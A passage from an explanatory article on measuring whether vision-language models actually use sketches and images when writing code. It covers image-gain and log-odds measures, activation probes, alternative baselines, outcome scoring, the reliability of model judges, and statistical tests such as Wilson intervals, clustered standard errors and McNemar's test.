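In both languages, scrambling the letters hurt even the least affected VLM more than either traditional program, although accuracy on real pages doesn't separate the two kinds of system. Karamolegkou and colleagues consider this difference the clearest sign that the VLMs rely on their knowledge of the language, but acknowledge that unfamiliar letter sequences may simply be harder for the models to read. The error rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't show whether the wrong letters formed real words. The researchers did check this on the real pages, where 27.2% of the Greek words that VLMs misread came out as other real words, compared with 17.1% for Kraken and 21.2% for Tesseract.

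The researchers then calculated image gain for the VLMs' transcriptions of the real pages, using the formula above. They compared correct text with three kinds of error: wrong accents or similar small slips, Latin letters in place of Greek ones, and a different Greek word. These are the median gains for Greek:

| What the model wrote | olmOCR-2-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 0.68 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
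| Wrong accent | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.88 |
| Different word | 0.17 | 1.97 | 2.04 |
| Latin letters | 5.67 | 5.14 | 4.10 |

The image had usually contributed almost nothing when olmOCR-2 wrote a different word, as one would expect of a guess. But when Qwen3-VL-8B made the same kind of error, the image had made the wrong word about seven times as probable. Similar-looking errors can therefore have different causes, which a behavioural test would not distinguish.

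The evidence for the olmOCR-2 result is weak, though. Within the same page, its wrong words had a gain 0.31 lower than its wrong accents (p = 0.031). If that p-value is uncorrected, a standard correction for testing three models would raise it to about 0.06. The evidence for the Qwen3-VL-8B difference, 0.68 in the opposite direction, is much stronger (p < 0.001). In Arabic, wrong words had lower median gains than small slips in all three models. Because the gains were measured on real pages, they can't explain the errors on the scrambled ones.

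The table also shows that image gain measures dependence on the image, not correctness. Latin letters have the highest gains in all three models, although they are always wrong. Something on the page evidently prompted them, probably letters that look similar. Correct text has a low gain because so much of it is predictable.

Results from one of the study's attempted remedies also suggest that tokens that depend on the image are not reliably correct. The remedy, M3ID, adds a multiple of the image gain to each candidate token's score, so the model favours such tokens. It lowered the median character error rate of the two Qwen models by 1.06 and 1.73 points in Greek, but raised it by 7.76 and 2.91 points in Arabic.

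### Mirage Probes

Besides probabilities, an open model exposes its *activations*, the numbers each layer computes for each token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from them. Asadi and colleagues had found that models confidently describe images that don't exist. Following up in *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had answered a question without relying on the picture.

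The researchers needed labelled examples to train a probe, but they couldn't tell from an answer alone whether the model had used the image. So they asked each question again without the image and labelled the original answer by comparing the two answers.

| Response without the image | Label for the answer with the image |
|---|---|
| the same answer in similar words | mirage-like |
| an admission that the model can't tell without the image | not mirage-like |
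| a different answer, or the same one in quite different words | ambiguous, left out |

The wording of a question might reveal the label, so the researchers also had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question in four ways. Sometimes one version produced a mirage-like answer and another did not. This gave them pairs of answers about the same image and essentially the same question.

Across benchmarks, probes trained on these pairs and applied to the main stream of activations between layers were right 65–75% of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 57–72% for a 32B Qwen3 model. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers scored 58–67% for Ovis and 45–59% for Qwen3. The activations therefore contain some information about the label that the words don't, but not a lot. On a medical benchmark with only 18 training examples for Ovis2.5-2B, one set of probes scored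 63.33%, below the word-based classifier's 66.67%, although Ben-Levi and colleagues write that their probes beat it in every comparison.

Another kind of probe, using the difference between the activations with and without the image, did far better, with up to 97.4% accuracy. But the label depends on how the model responds without the image, and this probe uses information about the model's state in that condition, so some of its accuracy comes from how the label is defined.

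The label is only a proxy for ignoring the image. In sketch-to-code, a notebook with an 80/20 split would count as mirage-like even if the model had copied "80/20" from the whiteboard. Conversely, a model that correctly flags a missing sketch may still make little use of one that is provided. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are heuristic and the results correlational. They hypothesize that some mirages come from clues in the question and others from a false image that the model constructs internally.

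Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. In *To See or To Please* (2026), Hong and Quan trained probes that could tell a black image from a real one with at least 99% accuracy in all nine open models tested. Yet when the image was black, the models still made up answers at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%. Similarly, a probe might recover "0.35" from the activations of a model that then writes 0.2. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. The CounterCount experiment did something similar by increasing attention to the relevant part of the image, which improved accuracy only slightly.

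### Why a missing image is a poor baseline

Image gain uses the model's behaviour without an image to measure what it would have written from the text alone. But developers train VLMs largely on prompts with images, and removing the image can disrupt their behaviour in other ways. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B with Vicuna-1.5-7B, the language model it was built from, on questions that need no image. LLaVA answered 39.77% correctly and Vicuna 53.87%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 42 percentage points for LLaVA and 20 for Vicuna.

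In another test, the researchers replaced photographs with written descriptions, and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.29% to 72.30%. When software drew new pictures from those descriptions, accuracy recovered to 84.36%, although the pictures added no information about the original photographs. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and newer ones may handle missing images better. But if a model becomes overconfident without an image, it will give its default too much probability and everything else too little, so the gain of a drawn deviation will look too large.

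The presence of a picture can also change the output, regardless of what it shows. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 VLMs to decide how literally to take a phrase in a sentence and told them to ignore the accompanying picture. Adding a picture that matched the phrase's meaning in the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown. Someone who only compared results with and without a picture would have attributed the effect to the pictures' content, when it came mostly from their presence.

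For a pipeline sketch, a better baseline is the same sketch with one element erased. The evaluator computes the probability of `0.35` with the full sketch and again with only the ratio erased, so the model sees a whiteboard both times. The evaluator also uses a third version, with "test 0.15", to check whether the model responds to the specific number or just to the presence of one.

Another option is to measure the model's attention to the image, which *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses alongside changes in probability. This needs no second run, but a model can attend to part of the image without that part affecting the code.

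### What it adds to behavioural tests

These methods need more access than most commercial models allow. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how images shift the output probabilities of 21 open models but could not do so for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The evaluator has to score the same text under both conditions, so access to the probabilities of newly generated tokens is not enough. The methods can also fail on models with open weights. Karamolegkou and colleagues could calculate image gain for only three of their five VLMs, because the software for the other two did not support a valid comparison.

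Image gain is also hard to use when the model leaves out a drawn step, because the notebook contains no token to score. The evaluator can instead write two versions of the notebook, with and without the step, and compare how probable each becomes when the sketch includes the step. Equivalent code causes another difficulty, because a model that tends to write `train_size=0.65` may give `test_size=0.35` a low probability even though it has read the ratio correctly.

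The method is most useful when the sketch has influenced the model without changing the output. For example, in *Seeing without Looking*, researchers blacked out an object in a photograph and asked whether it was there. Qwen3-VL-32B still said yes 90% of the time, compared with 96% before. Across the models tested, the preference for "yes" over "no" had weakened, but little of this change was visible in the answers alone.

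The same can happen with a split ratio. Suppose a tool always picks the most probable token and writes 0.2 whether the sketch says "test 0.35" or the ratio is erased. A behavioural test finds no effect. The probabilities after `test_size=` might tell a different story, as in this invented example:

| Sketch | Probability of 0.2 | Probability of 0.35 | Probability of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ratio erased | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
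| "test 0.35" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.001 |

The drawn ratio made 0.35 sixty times as probable, so it influenced the model while it was writing the code, but the default remained more probable. If the probability of 0.85 had risen instead, the model would probably have misread the 3 as an 8. If neither probability had risen, the drawn ratio would probably have had no influence at that point. This test helps diagnose the hardest case in the previous section, in which a model transcribes the ratio correctly and can code it from typed text, yet writes the default when it works directly from the sketch.

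Probabilities can also show whether a model read an element that matches its default. Suppose drawing "test 0.2" raises the probability of 0.2 from 0.90 to 0.99. The code will nearly always be the same, and the image gain is only 0.10 because the probability was already high. Ma and colleagues use a measure that is less compressed near 1, the change in the *log-odds*:

log-odds gain = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

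Here p₁ is the probability with the image and p₀ the probability without it, or in this case with the ratio erased. The result is 2.40, because the odds of the tool writing 0.2 rise from 9 to 1 without the ratio to 99 to 1 with it. An evaluator who only counted outputs would need well over a hundred runs of each version of the sketch to detect that difference reliably, and could not detect it at all if the tool always picked the most probable token.

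## Scoring the code and counting the results

Most evaluators can't look inside the model, so they have to rely on the notebooks it produces. They have to determine what each program does at the drawn element, assign the notebook one outcome, and judge how far the outcome counts support a conclusion about the model.

### Finding the element in the code

Suppose the ferry-bookings sketch has "test 33%" beside the split box. A script can *parse* each notebook, which means breaking the code into calls, arguments and assignments without running it. The script looks for `train_test_split` and reads `test_size`. It also needs rules for other ways of writing the same split, such as `train_size=0.67` or a ratio stored in a variable several cells earlier. Parsing is fast and works on notebooks that crash.

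Running the program covers cases that nobody wrote a rule for. The evaluator supplies an invented table of 1,000 bookings and records how many rows the program uses for training and testing. If the counts are 670 and 330, the program followed the sketch, however the model wrote the split. Running the program also exposes code that has no effect. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) audited a published collection of programs and tests and found that one set of tests defined its checks but never called them. No program could fail those checks, even though a parser would have found them in the file.

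Gomes and colleagues decided against both methods. Participants could use many different libraries, so writing software to check every step would have taken too much work, and the generated notebooks rarely ran from start to finish. Testing one element is easier because the parser needs rules only for that element, and the evaluator can repair a wrong file name or a missing import before running the program, as long as the repair doesn't change the element being tested. If parsing and running give different ratios, the evaluator uses the ratio from the run.

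### Five outcomes

Each notebook gets exactly one outcome for the drawn element.

| Outcome | What the notebook contains | Example for "test 33%" |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | the drawn element | holds out 33% of the rows |
| Reversion | the model's default, without comment | holds out 20% |
| Misreading | neither the drawn element nor the default | holds out 38% |
| Open correction | something else, with a note on what it replaces | holds out 20% and mentions the 33% on the sketch |
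| Absent | no code for the element | never splits the rows |

The safest method is to record the value in the code before looking at the sketch, then compare the two. The recorded value also helps with doubtful cases, such as when the model writes 25% but the sketch shows 33%. The model may have misread the sketch or fallen back on its second most common choice, so the label "misreading" is provisional until a transcription test supports it. If the code calls `train_test_split` without a size, the ratio counts as absent because the model didn't write one.

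Some elements cannot have all five outcomes. An arrow has only two directions, so misreading a reversed arrow produces the same code as reverting to the default direction. When a customary step is deliberately missing from the sketch, code that omits the step has followed the sketch.

### Why pass rates hide reversions

A pass rate is the share of programs that pass a set of tests. A notebook that holds out 20% of the rows runs as well as one that holds out 33%, and its confusion matrix looks as convincing. Both notebooks will pass tests that check only whether the program splits the rows, trains a random forest and draws the matrix.

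Adding a test for the ratio helps only if enough of the sketches show something unusual. The model in the earlier invented example wrote correct code for 98% of the sketches that showed defaults and 60% of those that deviated from them. If nine in ten sketches in a benchmark showed defaults, this model would score 94% overall.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, measured the difference with text prompts. Each task description left a choice open. For example, "Remove duplicates from a list" could mean keeping the original order (rule A) or sorting the result (rule B). The prompt included three worked examples that fitted one of the rules. The researchers then ran each program on 30 new inputs where the two rules gave different results, and counted it as following a rule only if all 30 outputs matched that rule.

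Qwen2.5-Coder-7B followed rule A 73.9% of the time when given examples of it, compared with 70.8% when given no examples. With examples of rule B, it followed rule B in only 21.1% of cases and still wrote rule A in 65.0%. A benchmark that used only rule A would have given this model a respectable pass rate and missed nearly all its reversions. Qwen3.8-27B followed rule A in 95.6% of cases and rule B in 70.3%. It wrote both rules correctly every time when the prompt described them in words, so its failures with the examples didn't come from a lack of programming skill.

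Code that runs can also produce something far from what the user drew. *From Charts to Code* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing programs that reproduce charts. GPT-5.2's programs ran 97% of the time. They scored 80 out of 100 when software compared the plotted objects with those in the original chart, but only 44 when a model judge compared the images. The two scores use different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show how many charts were wrong. The choice of measure still matters. Programs from one small model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, ran 82% of the time but scored less than 3 on the image comparison.

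### How reliable are model judges?

A model judge needs no parsing rules and can assess things that are hard to parse, such as whether a note in the notebook amounts to an open correction. But the evaluator has to know what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

Gomes and colleagues checked their judge against manual grading of some of the notebooks that participants submitted. Its verdicts matched the manual grades on 63 of 68 outline items and 36 of 46 details. Its precision, the share of items it passed that were correct, was 59 of 64 for the outline and 26 of 35 for details. This means the judge wrongly passed five outline items and nine details, and wrongly failed one detail.

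| | Outline | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with manual grading | 63 of 68 | 36 of 46 |
| Correct items that the judge passed | 59 of 59 | 26 of 27 |
| Missing or wrong items that the judge passed | 5 of 9 | 9 of 19 |

So the judge passed about half of the faults. Its high agreement on the outline came mostly from the many correct items, which a judge that passes nearly everything will usually get right. A reversion is a fault, so the last row is the relevant one here.

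If an evaluator knows both error rates, a standard formula can correct a judged score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give it as

true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct items that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of faulty items that it rejects. For the outline, sensitivity was 1 and specificity 4/9, so the formula corrects the 2024 study's 79% to about 53%. For details, the formula turns 36% into an impossible −23%.

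One likely reason is that the specificity for details comes from only 19 faulty items, so the true value could be anywhere from about 32% to 73%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected scores can become unstable when the sample of hand-graded items is small. The other likely reason is that the formula assumes the judge makes each kind of error equally often in both sets of notebooks, which may not be true here. Participants had already edited the hand-graded notebooks, and the faults they left may be harder to spot than those in freshly generated code. The 53% is therefore no more trustworthy than the −23%, but there is still good reason to suspect that the original scores are too high.

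*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as judges of charts drawn by generated code. In one part, the judge had to accept an edited chart if it contained the requested change and no others, and reject it otherwise. In another, it had to decide whether a chart faithfully reproduced an original. The table gives percentages.

| Judge | Good edits accepted | Flawed edits rejected | Good copies accepted | Flawed copies rejected |
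|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1 | 64.0 | 93.6 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 69.6 | 64.7 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 77.3 | 32.6 | 98.1 | 9.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT, without reasoning | 60.1 | 73.8 | 3.9 | 99.4 |
| Average of all 26 | 81.7 | 41.8 | 74.7 | 50.3 |

Most judges were too lenient, especially with edits, the task that most resembles checking a deviation. A few were far too strict. GPT-5.2 was lenient with edits and strict with copies, so an evaluator can't assume a judge's error rates on one task hold for another.

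Wu and colleagues also asked the judges to pick the better of two charts, then repeated each question with the charts in the opposite order. A judge got credit only if it picked the better chart both times. Gemini 3 Pro did this for 95.0% of pairs, but the average across judges was 35.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-VL chose the first chart 99.9% of the time. A majority vote over up to nine runs helped some proprietary judges but did little for most open ones, because voting can't remove a mistake that a judge makes consistently.

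These judges date from 2025 or earlier and had to look at images. Newer models do much better on short programs in text form. When asked only for a verdict, the six models that Farrag tested in late 2026 wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 1.0% of faulty ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, they wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs, compared with 20.3% under the collection's original labels and scoring. Those last two figures don't cover exactly the same programs, but much of the apparent error evidently came from the answer key rather than the judges. In a sketch test, the answer key is a person's reading of the drawing, and an error there would make faithful notebooks look wrong.

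A narrow question makes the judge's task easier. *CIFE* (2025) prompts the judge to check each constraint on its own and uses a separate prompt for general correctness. For the train/test split, "What share of the rows does this program hold out for testing?" is better than "Does this program follow the sketch?", because the answer doesn't depend on what the judge considers normal. Judges may also favour text that resembles their own output, according to research reviewed in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). A judge with the same 20% default as the model under test could easily accept a reversion to 20% as normal.

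The evaluator can test for this by restoring common defaults in notebooks that follow the sketch. For example, the evaluator could change `test_size=0.33` to `test_size=0.2` and leave the comment "hold out 33%" in place. A judge that passes this notebook is relying on the comment instead of the code. Gomes and colleagues did a similar check while developing their judge, deleting parts of perfect notebooks to see whether it detected the deletions.

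### An invented example with 80 runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 40 times on the ferry-bookings sketch with the ratio erased and 40 times with "test 33%" in place. All the numbers here are invented.

| Test share in the code | Ratio erased | "test 33%" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 6 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 33% | 0 | 31 |
| 38% | 0 | 3 |

The default is 20%, with a top-1 share of 85%. When the sketch shows 33%, the model follows it in 31 of 40 runs, a follow rate of 77.5%. It reverts to the default in six runs and misreads the number in three.

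Another 40 runs would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% *confidence interval* shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Evaluators who calculate such intervals in this way will capture the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and never goes below 0% or above 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 62% to 88% for 31 of 40 runs, 7% to 29% for reversions, and 3% to 20% for misreadings. The model clearly uses the drawn number, since it never wrote 33% when that number was missing from the sketch. But a 6–3 split among nine failures could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that reversions are more common than misreadings.

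The number of runs needed depends on the question. Forty runs are plenty to identify 20% as the default, but if it appears in 85% of them, the interval for that share runs from 71% to 93%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take roughly 200 runs. Showing that a deviation is rare also takes many runs. If 33% never appears in 40 runs with the ratio erased, the model might still write it up to 7% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs in which 33% never appears.

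Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, makes the runs more alike but doesn't improve the evidence. At a temperature of zero, this model would probably write 20% every time the ratio was missing, and the evaluator would never learn that it sometimes writes 25%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

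### Runs that share a sketch

The interval of 62% to 88% treats the 40 runs as independent. That is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know how often the model follows this sketch. But all 40 runs share the same handwriting and layout, so they can't show how often the model would follow a ratio in someone else's sketch.

Suppose instead that eight people draw the sketch and the model gets each drawing five times. It follows five of the drawings every time, and the other three four times, twice and never. The total is again 31 of 40, but most of the variation is now between drawings. The usual *standard error*, a measure of how far an average is likely to be from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 6.6 percentage points. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such data. For each drawing, the evaluator adds up the differences between its results (1 for followed, 0 for not followed)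 and the overall average, and squares the sum:

standard error = (1/n) × √(total of the squared sums for all drawings)

This gives 12.5 points, almost twice as much. The 95% interval now runs from about 53% to the 100% ceiling, and even that is a rough estimate because there are only eight drawings.

Corrections of this size are common. Miller found a clustered standard error three times the usual one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

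The experiment by Liang and colleagues shows how this happens. They wrote six versions of each of 20 tasks. For nine tasks, Qwen3.8-27B followed whichever rule the examples showed in all six versions, and for three tasks it never did. Its overall rate was 65.8%. Repeatedly resampling whole tasks gave an interval of 47.5% to 83.1%, while treating the 120 versions as independent would have given about 57% to 74%. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do this resampling automatically.

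Adding drawings therefore usually reduces the standard error more than repeating runs of the same drawings. Miller considers a case where the success rates for individual questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Under that assumption, running 40 drawings once each gives a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, while running eight drawings five times each gives 12.1. The evaluator still needs a few runs per drawing to see whether the model fails on it consistently or occasionally.

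### The two anecdotes from 2024

Gomes and colleagues support their case against memorisation with two examples, P4's 75/25 split and P13's wrong target. As a sample, that is two successes in two trials. After n successes and no failures, the highest failure rate within a one-sided 95% bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model succeeds in both of two trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 78%, because a model that failed 78% of the time would succeed twice in a row about one time in 20. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 straight successes.

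Even the 78% assumes that the examples are a random sample, but the researchers presumably chose them because GPT-4o had followed the sketch. They don't report how many of the 19 sketches departed from common practice. If six did, and GPT-4o had an even chance of following each, it would have followed at least two of them 89% of the time. We should therefore expect two good examples even from a model that reverts to common practice half the time.

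The examples are better evidence that GPT-4o read those two elements. The strength of that evidence is measured by the *likelihood ratio*, the ratio used earlier to compare reading with memory. Suppose that a model ignoring the sketch writes 75/25 in 12.5% of runs, as in the invented example, and that a model reading it does so in 95%. P4's notebook then favours reading by 0.95/0.125, or 7.6 to 1. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of reading is now about 88%. P13's wrong target probably has a much higher ratio, but nobody has measured how often GPT-4o picks a wrong target without a sketch.

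### Testing paired results

When a model attempts the same problems under two conditions, the problems with the same result in both don't help to show which condition is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If b problems succeed only in the first condition and c only in the second, then

statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the conditions are equally good, b and c should be similar, and the statistic will exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. Yang, Hu and colleagues used this test to compare VeriGround with other models on circuit diagrams. Their published percentages also let readers compare each model's results when given the diagram with its results when given a blank image.

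| Model and names | Solved only with the diagram | Solved only with the blank image | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, ordinary names | 16 | 34 | 5.78 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary names | 17 | 21 | 0.24 |
| Opus 4.6, neutral names | 11 | 17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4, neutral names | 31 | 1 | 26.28 |

The results for neutral names confirm the pattern in the earlier counts. With ordinary names, the diagram seems to have made Opus 4.6 worse. The p-value is about 0.016, meaning that if the diagram had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 1.6% of experiments. But the benchmark covered eight models, and making more comparisons increases the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. This result would not be significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Yang, Hu and colleagues applied to their own comparisons. An evaluator who tests six kinds of deviation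 on several models needs the same correction.

GPT-5.4's result changed for 38 problems, about as often in one direction as in the other, so its 0.24 doesn't mean that it ignored the diagrams when the names were ordinary. The diagram may have helped with some circuits and hindered with others, or the changes may have been due to chance.

The same test works for matched pairs of sketches, where b is the number of pairs in which the model follows only the default version and c is the number in which it follows only the deviation. The test takes one result per sketch, so it doesn't suit repeated runs. For repeated runs, the evaluator can calculate each sketch's follow rate, take the difference within each pair, and base the standard error on these differences.
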